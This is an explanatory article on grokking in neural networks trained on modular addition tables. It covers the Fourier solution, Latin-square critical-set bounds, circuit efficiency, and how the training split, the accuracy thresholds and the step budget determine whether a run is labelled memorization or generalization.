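# How the choice of training split decides whether networks on modular arithmetic appear to memorize or generalize

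## The modular addition table and how networks are tested on it

In modular addition, numbers wrap around to zero at a fixed number, the modulus p. A clock works this way with p = 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. The inputs and the answer all lie between 0 and p − 1.

There are only p numbers to combine, so the whole operation fits into a p × p operation table whose cell (a, b) holds (a + b) mod p. Researchers use this table to study how neural networks learn. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights step by step until the outputs match a set of examples. A network that matches its examples may have stored them one by one, or it may compute something that also gives right answers elsewhere. This is easy to check with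 the table, because researchers can train the network on some cells and test it on the others. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) compares these models, which are small enough to examine in full, to the fruit flies of neuroscience.

### A table with blanks

Here is the table for p = 5. Thirteen training cells show their answers, and question marks stand in the twelve held-out cells.

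| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | ? | 0 |
| **2** | ? | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 0 | ? | ? |
| **4** | ? | 0 | ? | 2 | ? |

A reader who knows the rule can fill in row 3, column 4: 3 + 4 = 7, and 7 − 5 = 2. The training fraction, the share of cells used for training, is 13/25, or 52%. The blanks are scattered, as they would be after a random split, in which every cell has the same chance of being used for training. In a structured holdout, the experimenter instead withholds cells in a pattern, such as a whole row.

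*Grokking* (2022), by Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI, began this line of work. It describes training on part of such a table as filling in its blanks, "much like solving a Sudoku puzzle". The comparison holds only in part, because the network starts with just the filled cells and isn't given the rules, as a Sudoku player is.

Real experiments use bigger tables. At p = 97 the table has 9,409 cells, which an even split divides into 4,705 and 4,704, and at p = 113 it has 12,769. The network that Power and colleagues used has about 400,000 weights, not counting those that represent the input symbols. That is roughly 85 weights for every training cell in an even split at p = 97, which is ample room to store the answers. When they replaced the answers in up to 3,000 training cells with wrong ones, training accuracy still reached 100%.

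### What the network receives

Each number enters the network as a separate symbol. The simplest encoding is a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in the position for that number and 0s everywhere else. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, joins the vectors for a and b end to end, so at p = 97 the input has 194 entries, two of which are 1. Any two different one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so 3 is no closer to 4 than to 90, and the encoding gives the network no information about the numbers' order or size.

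Many networks first turn each symbol into an embedding, a vector whose values start out random and change during training. Power and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and gave it each equation as a string of symbols: a, the operation sign, b, and an equals sign. The network scores each of the p possible answers and predicts the one with the highest score. Random guessing is right about once in p tries, or about 1% of the time when p = 97.

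The symbols carry so little information that, according to the same paper, addition modulo p − 1 and multiplication modulo a prime p (leaving out zero) are the same task for such a network. For example, when p = 5, renaming 0, 1, 2, 3 as 1, 2, 4, 3 (the successive powers of 2 modulo 5) turns the sum 1 + 2 = 3 (mod 4) into the product 2 × 4 = 3 (mod 5), and every other cell carries over in the same way. A network can therefore learn about addition only from which symbols occur together in the training cells.

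Training accuracy is the percentage of training cells that the network answers correctly. Held-out accuracy, also called test or validation accuracy, is the same percentage for the withheld cells. Training minimizes the loss, which also penalizes correct answers given with too little confidence, so the loss can keep falling and the weights can keep changing after training accuracy reaches 100%.

A network can reach high held-out accuracy only if the table has a pattern to learn. Gromov counts p^(p²) ways to fill a p × p table, and the overwhelming majority are random, so no set of training cells helps predict the rest. Networks also fail to generalize on some tables defined by simple formulas. Power and colleagues found no generalization on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 when training on up to 95% of the table.

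### Grokking

Power and colleagues reported that held-out accuracy can rise long after training accuracy, although one would expect the two to rise more or less together or the held-out accuracy to stay low for good. In their best-known run, they trained a network on a random half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely rose before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. They named this late rise grokking.

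The famous curve from Power and colleagues shows division modulo 97, though later papers often take addition as the original case. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the original OpenAI setup as addition modulo 97 with a random half of the examples in training. Power and colleagues did try addition with the same modulus, but as one of several operations. The long delay in the division curve partly reflects the settings they chose for it. They stopped most of their experiments at 100,000 steps and used weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero and speeds up generalization. For the division run, they switched weight decay off and allowed a million steps to emphasize how late generalization can begin.

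### The Fourier solution

Power and colleagues had noticed circles when they plotted what their networks learned about modular addition. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) saw the embeddings of a transformer trained at p = 53 settle into a circle just as its held-out accuracy became perfect. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the full account in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they worked out from a one-layer transformer's weights how it was adding. They had trained it on 30% of the table for p = 113, about 3,830 cells, and tested it on the rest. It fitted the training cells quickly but generalized only after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

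The method, called the Fourier solution, treats numbers as angles. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/p and the frequency k is a whole number. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the sum wraps around modulo p because a full turn returns to the same point. For p = 5 and k = 1, each step is 72°. The blank at row 3, column 4 of the table above gives 216° + 288° = 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the angle for the number 2. The network's embeddings hold the sines and cosines of the angles rather than the angles themselves, and its later layers combine them using the identity cos(ω(a + b)) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb and the corresponding identity for sine. Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. In the example, the scores for c = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 are −0.81, 0.31,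 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the network answers 2.

At p = 113, the points on a single circle are too close together for this to work well. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1, but an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding the scores from several circles leaves only the right answer with a high total. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The evidence that it works this way is strong. A weighted sum of those five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly hurt performance, while deleting everything except the five cut the held-out loss by 70%. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with other frequencies.

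Other networks reach the right answers by somewhat different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that, at p = 59, a transformer without the usual attention mechanism averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The score in this "Pizza algorithm" has an extra factor, |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, so a single circle does badly on pairs that lie nearly opposite each other, and the network needs more circles to compensate. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both methods as versions of an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

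The circular picture has held up well for two-layer networks. Gromov wrote down cosine weights that solve the task and showed that ordinary training finds nearly the same ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained 512 hidden units at p = 23 and found that each converged to a single frequency. Researchers are still working out why training produces such weights. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trace it to the statistics of the training data, whereas *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a network with one hidden unit need not end up with a single frequency. Held-out accuracy doesn't show which mechanism a network has learned, because a Clock and a Pizza can both reach 100%.

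### From a curve to a verdict

Few papers take every network apart. Most plot the two accuracies over time and give the run a label. Liu and colleagues introduced the four labels in common use, and Tian and colleagues assign them by this rule:

| Training accuracy at the end | Held-out accuracy at the end | Held-out accuracy when training accuracy first reaches 95% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 95% or more | 50% or more | Comprehension |
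| 95% or more | 95% or more | below 50% | Grokking |
| 95% or more | below 95% | plays no part | Memorization |
| below 95% | below 95% | plays no part | Confusion |

The rule assigns the labels "memorization" and "generalization" using only three numbers, although the names suggest states of mind. Under this rule, a network that gets every training cell right and 94% of the held-out cells right is classed as memorizing. At p = 97 with an even split, that network has correctly filled in more than 4,400 cells it never saw in training, whereas guessing would have got about 48 right.

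How a run is classified depends on the thresholds used. Liu and colleagues check whether training and held-out accuracy each pass 90% within 100,000 steps, and they call the run grokking if held-out accuracy does so at least 1,000 steps after training accuracy. By their rule, the 94% network has generalized. Suppose that in another run, training accuracy passes 90% at step 400 and 95% at step 500, with held-out accuracy still at 20%. Held-out accuracy then passes 90% at step 1,100 and finishes at 99%. This run is grokking under Tian and colleagues' rule, but comprehension under Liu and colleagues' rule because the gap is only 700 steps.

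The length of training matters just as much. If Power and colleagues had ended their division run at 100,000 steps, the network would have been labelled as memorizing under either rule. Nanda and colleagues looked inside their network, so the label can be compared with what the network had learned. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its held-out loss stayed flat while the Fourier solution formed in its weights. Anyone who stopped at epoch 9,000 would have recorded memorization, even though the network had already built most of the mechanism for adding.

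Thresholds and training budgets are easy to find in a paper and to change afterwards. The effect of the split is harder to set aside, because held-out accuracy can only be interpreted relative to the split. Published random splits range from 30% of the table at p = 113, in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment, to 75% at p = 23, in He and colleagues' grokking run. Nanda and colleagues got everything from lasting failure to immediate success by varying the training fraction and the modulus. Pearce and colleagues call grokking "a contingent phenomenon" for similar reasons. Tian and colleagues kept the network, training procedure, table and number of training cells fixed, and changed only which cells were used for training. Held-out accuracy climbed to nearly 100% with a random split, but stayed low in all ten repetitions with a different choice of cells.

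Whether a network is said to have memorized or grokked can change when the experimenter withholds different cells of the table, so the label can hardly be a fact about the network alone. People still report such results as facts about networks, so for each one we have to ask whether it describes the network or the split. Researchers also disagree about whether completing a finite table amounts to learning an algorithm.

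## What the training cells determine by themselves

A network's held-out accuracy depends partly on how much information the training cells provide about the others. A perfect reasoner with unlimited time could fill in the other cells only as far as the training cells and its assumptions about the table allow. Without any assumptions, the training cells provide no evidence about the rest. If the reasoner knows that the table is addition with the numbers renamed, 3% of the cells can be enough to fill in the rest. A network isn't given such an assumption, so something in its design or training has to take the assumption's place.

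### If any table is possible

If every table is equally likely, the reasoner can only guess the answer in a held-out cell. For each way of filling the other held-out cells, p tables match the training cells, one for each possible answer in this cell.

Luck won't help much either, whatever the method of prediction, as Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*. At p = 97, with 30% of the table in training, the chance of getting even a tenth of the held-out cells right is less than one in 10⁴⁶.

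### If the table is a Latin square

Row a of the addition table lists a + 0, a + 1, a + 2 and so on modulo p, so it contains each of the p numbers exactly once. Each column does too. Mathematicians call an n × n table with this property a Latin square of order n. A finished Sudoku is a Latin square of order 9 in which each 3 × 3 box also contains every digit once.

A reasoner who knows only the Latin property, and not that the table represents addition, can complete the small table for p = 5 from the previous section by elimination. Row 0 already holds 0, 2 and 3, and column 4 holds 0 and 1, so the blank where they meet must be 4. Column 4 now holds 0, 1 and 4, and row 3 holds 0 and 3, so the blank at row 3, column 4 must be 2, which matches the sum 3 + 4 mod 5. The other ten blanks can be filled in the same way.

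A critical set is a set of filled cells that fits exactly one Latin square and stops doing so if any cell is removed. According to Bean's *Critical Sets in Latin Squares and Associated Structures* (2001), the statistician John Nelder invented the concept in 1977 and asked how small and how large such sets can be. The conjectured minimum for an n × n square was ⌊n²/4⌋, or n²/4 rounded down. For decades, the proven lower bounds were much weaker. Cavenagh and Ramadurai's *On the distances between Latin squares and the smallest defining set size* (2016) showed that the minimum grows at least as fast as n^(3/2), and Hatami and Qian later raised the lower bound to n²/10,000 for large n.

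Bean proved the full conjecture in *A counting proof for the smallest critical set in a Latin square* (October 2026). AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced much of the proof under Bean's direction. The theorem states that if a partly filled square of order n has fewer than ⌊n²/4⌋ filled cells, the number of ways to complete it as a Latin square is even. Training cells come from a real table, which is one completion, so when there are fewer than ⌊n²/4⌋ of them, at least one other Latin square also fits them.

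At order 3 the threshold is two cells. With only a 0 in the top left corner, the top row can continue with 1 2 or 2 1, and in either case the second row can start with 1 or 2. These two choices determine the remaining cells. The four completions, with slashes between the rows, are 012/120/201, 012/201/120, 021/102/210 and 021/210/102. Only the first has a 1 in the bottom right corner, so adding that cell determines the whole square.

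Bean's proof finds the parity without listing completions. It gives each possible placement, "symbol s in column c", a tag x_cs. Each way of finishing a row is a product of tags, and the proof adds these products to get a sum for the row. With columns and symbols numbered from 0, the sum for the top row in the example is x₁₁x₂₂ + x₁₂x₂₁. Multiplying out the sums for all three rows gives one term for each way of finishing the rows independently, 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 in all, and most of these repeat a symbol in some column. A completion uses exactly once each placement that the filled cells have not already supplied. The number of completions is therefore the coefficient of the product that contains each of those tags once.

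Since only the parity matters, equal products cancel in pairs, and any product that contains the same tag twice can be dropped. Bean next adds 1 to k = ⌊n/2⌋ diagonal entries of the n × n table of tags. This leaves the coefficient unchanged, because a product that includes one of the added 1s has too few tags. With the 1s in place, row and column operations can shrink the table to (n − k) × (n − k) entries, while each row's products lose at most k factors.

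If the square has m filled cells, every remaining product takes at least n(n − k) − m factors from the smaller table. When m is below k(n − k), which equals ⌊n²/4⌋, there are more factors than the table's (n − k)² entries. Each product must then repeat some entry, whose square cancels, so no product survives and the coefficient is even. In the example with one filled cell, at least five factors must come from four entries. With two filled cells, four factors can come from four entries without a repeat, so the argument fails at exactly the number of filled cells where a unique completion becomes possible.

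For the tables in grokking experiments, the threshold is 2,352 cells at p = 97 and 3,192 at p = 113, a quarter of the table in both cases.

### Why a random quarter is not enough

A quarter of the table is enough only if it contains the right cells. The standard choice for addition, which Bean uses to show that the threshold is attainable, is the set of cells whose ordinary sum a + b is either less than k or at least n + k. These cells form two triangles in opposite corners, each with 1,176 cells at p = 97. The reasoner starts at the top right and works leftwards along each row. For n = 5, the top row starts with 0 and 1 and the last column ends with 2 and 3, so the top right cell must be 4. The cell to its left must then be 3, and each remaining cell follows from the ones before it.

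Random cells offer no such starting point. Elimination fills in a blank directly when each of the n − 1 wrong answers appears in the blank's row or column. Each wrong answer occurs once in the row and once in the column. If a fraction α of the cells is in training, the chance that at least one of these two cells is included is 1 − (1 − α)². Ghandehari, Hatami and Mahmoodian, in *On the size of the minimum critical set of a Latin square*, multiply these chances together and get (1 − (1 − α)²)^(n−1) as the chance that elimination fills in the blank. At n = p = 97 and α = 25%, that is about 3 in 10³⁵. At 50% it is about one in a trillion. Even at 75% it is about one in 500, which would let the reasoner fill in about five of the 2,352 blanks straight away.

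When the training cells are a random quarter of the table, more than one complete table usually fits them, so even cleverer reasoning than direct elimination can't determine the rest. A Latin trade is a set of cells whose contents can change so that the whole table remains a Latin square. If all the cells of a trade are held out, the training cells fit both versions of the table. Swapping two whole rows is one such trade, but much smaller ones exist. Cavenagh and Ramadurai cite results that put the smallest trade in the addition table for p = 97 between 16 and about 33 cells.

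Shifting a 33-cell trade along the rows and columns, or multiplying both operands by a constant, gives up to about 900,000 copies at p = 97. A training set made of a random quarter of the table misses all 33 cells of a given copy in about one of every 13,000 splits. On average, then, dozens of copies lie entirely among the held-out cells, and each gives another Latin square that agrees with every training cell.

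### Networks that succeed with fewer cells

Real networks can complete the addition table from less than a quarter of it. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained networks on 1,882 random cells at p = 97, which is 20% of the table and 470 cells short of the Latin threshold. All five one-layer transformers and all five multilayer perceptrons, a simpler kind of network, passed 99% accuracy on the other 7,527 cells.

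The evidence from these runs has two gaps. First, the perceptrons add the embeddings of a and b together before doing anything else, so their output is the same for a + b and b + a, and each training cell also gives them the answer to its mirror image. Counting the mirror cells, they have the answers to about 36% of the table. The transformers also receive the positions of a and b, so their design doesn't give them the mirror cells. Second, 99% accuracy on the held-out cells doesn't rule out a Latin square other than addition. Bean's theorem guarantees a second Latin square but not how much it differs from addition, and a square that differs in only 33 cells would agree with addition on more than 99% of the held-out cells.

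Gu and colleagues' experiments close both loopholes. Their networks have separate embeddings for rows and columns, so fitting a cell doesn't automatically fit its mirror cell. The researchers trained five networks from different random starts on 2,936 cells (23%) at p = 113, and five on 8,904 cells (20%) at p = 211, where the Latin threshold is 11,130. All ten networks got every held-out cell right.

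In each of these runs, at least one Latin square other than the addition table fitted all the training cells, so Latin elimination cannot explain why the network arrived at addition. The training procedure must favour some of the tables that fit over others, and whether a network completes the addition table depends on this bias as well as on the training cells.

Manir and Rupa's experiments also show how much depends on the learner, because they used the same 1,882 training cells throughout. When they replaced the activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) in their successful perceptron with tanh, another common choice, only two of five networks reached 99% within 400,000 steps.

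### If the table is relabelled addition

Now let the reasoner know much more: the table is addition modulo a prime p, but someone has renamed the rows, the columns and the answers. This is a natural comparison for a network, which receives its numbers as arbitrary symbols anyway. The reasoner has to find a number ρ(a) for each row, κ(b) for each column and δ(c) for each answer so that every cell (a, b) with answer c satisfies

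ρ(a) + κ(b) = δ(c) (mod p).

Each training cell gives one linear equation, and there are 3p unknowns in total. *An enumeration of equilateral triangle dissections* (Drápal and Hämäläinen, 2009) translates cells into equations of the same form to cut triangles into smaller triangles. In one example, 12 cells involve 14 unknowns. Fixing the three unknowns in one cell leaves 11, which the equations from the other 11 cells determine.

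The equations connect cells that share neither a row nor a column. Suppose a column has answer x in row a and answer y in row a′. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the column's number and leaves ρ(a) − ρ(a′) = δ(x) − δ(y). Any other column whose cells in both rows are in training gives a second pair of answers with the same difference. That difference applies wherever those answers appear again, in any rows and columns.

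No number of cells can determine all 3p unknowns. Adding s to every row number, t to every column number and s + t to every answer number keeps all the equations true, and so does multiplying all the numbers by the same nonzero constant. These changes don't affect the table, so the reasoner can ignore them. They account for three degrees of freedom, which leaves 3p − 3 for the equations to determine. Each cell can determine at most one, so a reasoner using only linear equations needs at least 3p − 3 cells. At p = 97 that is 288 cells, or about 3% of the table.

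The first two rows and the first column, with one cell of the second row left out, reach this minimum. The second row is the first row shifted by a fixed amount around the hidden circle of numbers. The reasoner can start with an answer in the first row, read the answer below it, find that answer in the first row, and repeat. This puts all p answers in order around the circle, and the missing cell doesn't matter because it would only close the loop. The first column then shows how far each of the other rows is shifted. A reasoner who also uses the fact that no two rows have the same number might need slightly fewer cells. For example, if only one row's number is unknown, it must be the one left over.

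Random cells are less efficient because they are likely to leave some rows empty, and an empty row appears in no equation. With m random cells, a given row is empty with probability about e^(−m/p), so the expected number of empty rows is about p·e^(−m/p). This number falls to one when m reaches p ln p, or 444 cells at p = 97. Every column and every answer must also appear. The expected number of missing rows, columns and answers combined falls to one at p ln 3p, or about 550 cells, which is still under 6% of the table.

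The successful networks all lie between these two kinds of reasoner:

| p | Training cells in the successful runs | Fewest cells for a Latin reasoner, ⌊p²/4⌋ | Fewest cells for linear equations, 3p − 3 | Random cells needed to see the rows, about p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 (Manir and Rupa) | 1,882 | 2,352 | 288 | 444 |
| 113 (Gu and colleagues) | 2,936 | 3,192 | 336 | 534 |
| 211 (Gu and colleagues) | 8,904 | 11,130 | 630 | 1,129 |

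The networks had too few cells for someone who knows only that the table is a Latin square to fill in the rest. But they had four to eight times the roughly p ln p cells that someone who knows the table is relabelled addition would need. Their preference must therefore be more specific than "some Latin square", though they use the cells much less efficiently than that second person would.

### A preference for small weights

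Weight decay is one possible source of such a preference, because it can move a network that already fits its training cells towards solutions that fit them with smaller weights. Gu and colleagues study an idealized version of the end of this process. They consider all weight settings that score the correct answer in every training cell at least 1 higher than any other answer, and take those with the smallest sum of squared weights, the minimum-norm solutions. Several solutions may tie for the minimum, and they may fill in the held-out cells differently.

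The three classes in their theory depend on all these solutions together. Given a threshold for held-out accuracy, a table with a given set of training cells is all-good if every minimum-norm solution reaches the threshold, no-good if none does, and mixed if only some do. A single successful training run shows at most that one good solution exists, whereas in an all-good case training would succeed whichever minimum-norm solution it reached.

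Their main positive theorem covers finite abelian groups, which are finite sets with an operation that behaves like addition, in that the order and grouping of the operands don't matter and subtraction always works. Addition modulo p is the simplest example. The tables of these groups are all-good in the limit, meaning that for any fixed training fraction above zero, the held-out accuracy of even the worst minimum-norm solution approaches 100% as the table grows, for almost all random splits.

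The proof starts from the Fourier solution. Gu and colleagues construct a network that adds correctly in every cell using roughly log p frequencies, and they calculate how large its weights have to be. Because this network fits any set of training cells, no minimum-norm solution can have larger weights overall. They then count the error patterns that networks with such small weights can produce when they are wrong on a sizeable share of the table. The number of patterns grows more slowly than any exponential in p², while the chance that a random split misses nearly all the cells of a given pattern shrinks exponentially in p². So for almost every random split of a large enough table, every such network gets some training cells wrong.

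The theorem gives no figure for how large is large enough. Gu and colleagues' calculation suggests that the argument needs a training fraction well above (ln p)³/√p, but at p = 97 this expression is about 10, and a fraction can't exceed 1. The theorem also assumes that training finds a true minimum, which nobody has checked for a real run. It shows that a preference for small weights can be enough to pick out addition, but not that this happened in any network in the table above.

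Gu and colleagues prove the opposite for a Latin square chosen at random from all those of a given order. The chance that any learner seeing only the training cells reaches a fixed held-out accuracy goes to zero as the order grows. This is because there are at least (n/e²)^(n²) Latin squares of order n, while the learner can make only one prediction for each possible set of training answers, and each prediction is close to relatively few squares. Even at an ordinary size, such as order 97 with 30% of the cells in training, the bound practically rules out a held-out accuracy above about 84%, though it gives no information about lower ones. The theorem also leaves open whether a typical random square has some good minimum-norm solution that no learner could reliably identify.

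Gu and colleagues compared the two kinds of table at p = 97, training on 2,823 cells (30%). They made ten tables by randomly renaming the rows, columns and answers of the addition table. In theory, renaming only reorders entries in the embeddings and the output layer, so every solution for the addition table, including the minimum-norm ones, has a counterpart of the same size and accuracy for each renamed table. Renaming does change the table's formula, from x + y to a polynomial with more than 9,100 terms. As controls, they built eight Latin squares from random matchings. These need polynomials of the same degree as the renamed tables do, with about as many terms.

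Three networks were trained on each renamed table, making 30 runs in all. Every network first memorized its training cells and later generalized, with a median held-out accuracy of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.969. About 93% of the variation in when they generalized came from the random training seed, and little from the choice of relabelling. The 24 control runs also fitted their training cells, but none got more than 0.14% of the held-out cells right. The comparison is good evidence that the hidden structure of the table matters and the length of its formula doesn't. It tests trained networks, with 512 hidden units and a fixed 80,000 steps, and doesn't show which of the three classes either kind of table belongs to at this size.

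The control networks did much worse than the 1% expected from guessing, with a median accuracy of 0.046%, or three of the 6,586 held-out cells. Gu and colleagues explain how this can happen. In a Latin square, an answer that already appears in a cell's row or column is always wrong for that cell. A network that has memorized its training cells may well favour those answers, because it has learned to associate them with that row or column. Someone who knew only the Latin property would rule out about half of the 97 answers for a typical held-out cell and guess among the rest. They would be right about 2% of the time, some 45 times as often as the median control network.

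## How the training fraction changes the verdict

Networks can learn the structure of the addition table only if they train on enough of its cells. As the training fraction α rises and the rest of the setup stays fixed, their behavior usually goes through three stages. At low α, the network memorizes its training cells and does badly on the rest. At intermediate α, it still memorizes first but generalizes much later. At high α, training and held-out accuracy rise together.

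### From failure to no delay

In *Exploring Grokking*, Hu, Zhou and Yu (2024) trained transformers on addition modulo 97 with training fractions from 15% to 90%. At 15%, or 1,411 cells of the addition table, held-out accuracy was still close to zero after 25,000 epochs. At 30%, training accuracy reached 100% near step 200, but held-out accuracy rose sharply only around step 6,000 and reached 100% at step 9,100. At 75% and 90%, held-out accuracy rose almost as fast as training accuracy.

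These runs come from two different setups, so they can't be read as a single series. The 15% and 30% runs use a simple encoding, in which the network receives a, b and p and chooses among p answers. The 75% and 90% runs use OpenAI's original code, which draws the symbols for each equation from one long dictionary shared with other tasks. With that code, held-out accuracy began to rise only at about 40%, and generalization took around 6,000 epochs at 45% and 60%. So at 30% of the same table, the network with the simple encoding grokked, while the one in the original code memorized. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the encoding, but the network in the original code also had two layers and learned from 512 cells at a time, while the other had one layer and used all its training cells at every step.

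*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports all three stages in one setup at p = 113. With 1,000 or 1,500 training cells, held-out accuracy stayed below 50%. With 2,000 cells (16% of the table), the network memorized the training set within 500 steps and reached 100% held-out accuracy after about 3,500. With larger training sets, the time needed to memorize hardly changed, but held-out accuracy reached 100% after about 500 steps, which eliminated the delay.

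The critical fraction is the training fraction above which a network generalizes and below which it fails to. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) defines it for unlimited training, where a network above the critical fraction eventually generalizes perfectly and one below it never does. Real experiments stop, so a published critical fraction shows only where a particular setup stopped succeeding within its training steps. Whether a limit would remain with unlimited training is a separate question, and the best-known argument that it would concerns the resources memorizing requires.

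### The cost of memorizing

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from a network that contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms that turn inputs into scores. One has memorized the training cells and the other computes the sum, and both get every training cell right. Even then, raising the scores of the correct answers lowers the loss, but this requires larger weights. Weight decay discourages large weights by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares.

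A circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. Training can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn.

The size of the training set matters because memorizing more cells takes larger weights, while the general solution needs the same weights however many cells there are. When the experimenter adds a cell, the general circuit already gives the correct output for it, so its weights can stay the same. The memorizing circuit almost certainly gives the wrong output, so its weights must grow to store another answer. For a handful of cells, memorizing takes smaller weights than the general solution, and at some critical dataset size the two need equally large weights.

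To check this, Varma and colleagues separately measured how large the weights had to be for memorizing and for generalizing at p = 113. They trained some networks on random answers, so those networks could only memorize. They trained others on large parts of the table and confirmed that over 95% of the size of their scores came from the Fourier solution. To produce scores of the same size, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, while the generalizing networks did not. Individual runs varied considerably around this pattern, perhaps because some sets of frequencies need smaller weights than others.

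The account also predicts that generalization can reverse. If a network that has generalized continues training on fewer cells than the critical number, memorizing becomes more efficient than generalizing, and the network should switch to memorizing. Varma and colleagues trained a network on the full dataset, continued on small subsets, and saw this reversal, which they call ungrokking. Held-out accuracy dropped from high to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes. As they had also predicted, the drop came at almost the same size for every strength of weight decay, because the strength doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient.

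Ungrokking is better evidence for a true limit than any failure to generalize when training from scratch. A network that fails when trained from scratch may only have needed more time, but a network that ungroks had already learned the general solution and then lost it.

Near the critical size, the two circuits might both contribute to the output and leave the network with partial test accuracy. To look for this semi-grokking, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 cells (12% to 16% of the table). At least six ended with clearly partial generalization. The run they show in detail finished at 83% test accuracy, which counts as memorization under Tian and colleagues' rule. There is little evidence that such states last, since other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalized completely. Varma and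 colleagues guess that many of the partial runs would have done the same with more training.

### Later tests

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) repeats the dataset-size experiment on modular addition with networks of different widths. Wider networks reached near-perfect held-out accuracy with fewer training cells, so the critical dataset size depends on the network as well as the table. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite with film reviews, where larger networks needed more data. Their review classifier peaked at about 87% accuracy, though, so there was no exact rule for the network to switch to.

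The circuit-efficiency account depends on weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call its biggest limitation because networks sometimes grok without any. The account also doesn't explain why, in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), networks that had generalized lost their held-out accuracy after about ten million steps without weight decay, even though their training data had never changed. Stopping training later can therefore change the verdict in either direction.

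When weight decay is present, it does seem to cause generalization. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) either switched off weight decay or froze the overall size of the weights in six runs at the moment of memorization. None of the six generalized, while all three untouched runs did.

A second paper from an overlapping group, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such failures may only be very long delays. The researchers first recorded the weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) at which networks normally generalize, then held other networks at fixed multiples of that norm throughout training. These also generalized, but the time they took grew exponentially with the norm. By the fitted rate, holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubles the time. If training stopped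 after an ordinary number of steps, a network held well above its usual norm would therefore appear unable to generalize.

### The budget belongs to the split

A result at a given training fraction is hard to interpret without the number of training steps. Power and colleagues raised their usual limit from 100,000 steps to 500,000 when they measured how generalization time depends on the fraction. Under the shorter limit, the slow runs at low fractions would have looked like failures to generalize.

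Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tried to put a formula on that dependence. The experiment covered addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, with three network widths, four learning rates (which set the size of each training step), four strengths of weight decay and four training fractions: 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.97. That makes 384 combinations, nearly all run once, for up to 150,000 steps. The time until held-out accuracy passed 95% followed

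T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64),

where H is the width, D the training fraction, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. The fraction has by far the largest exponent. Doubling it cuts the time by a factor of 2^2.04, or about 4.1, while doubling the width cuts it by only 1.2.

Suppose a network generalizes after 10,000 steps at α = 0.5. The formula then gives these times at other fractions:

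| Training fraction | Steps to generalize | Verdict after 20,000 steps | Verdict after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5,000 | generalized | generalized |
| 0.50 | 10,000 | generalized | generalized |
| 0.30 | 28,000 | memorized | generalized |
| 0.25 | 41,000 | memorized | generalized |
| 0.15 | 117,000 | memorized | memorized |

With the same network and the same table, an experimenter who stops at 20,000 steps would place the critical fraction at about 36%, and one who stops at 100,000 would place it at about 16%.

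The figures for training fractions below 0.3 are extrapolated from the larger fractions in the experiment. When Kataria left out one fraction and predicted it from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, and one prediction in ten was off by more than a factor of 2.65. A typical error would leave the time at α = 0.25 above 20,000 steps, but one of the large errors could bring it below that.

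The exponent may also be too small. The fit uses only the 297 runs that generalized, leaving out 28 that broke down and 59 that ran out of steps. Slow runs are more likely at low fractions, so leaving them out probably makes the effect of the fraction look weaker than it is. A separate statistical model that includes the unfinished runs gives the same direction for each effect, but that doesn't confirm its size. The effect of the fraction was also weaker when weight decay was strong, so one exponent can't describe every setup. All the networks were perceptrons with two hidden layers.

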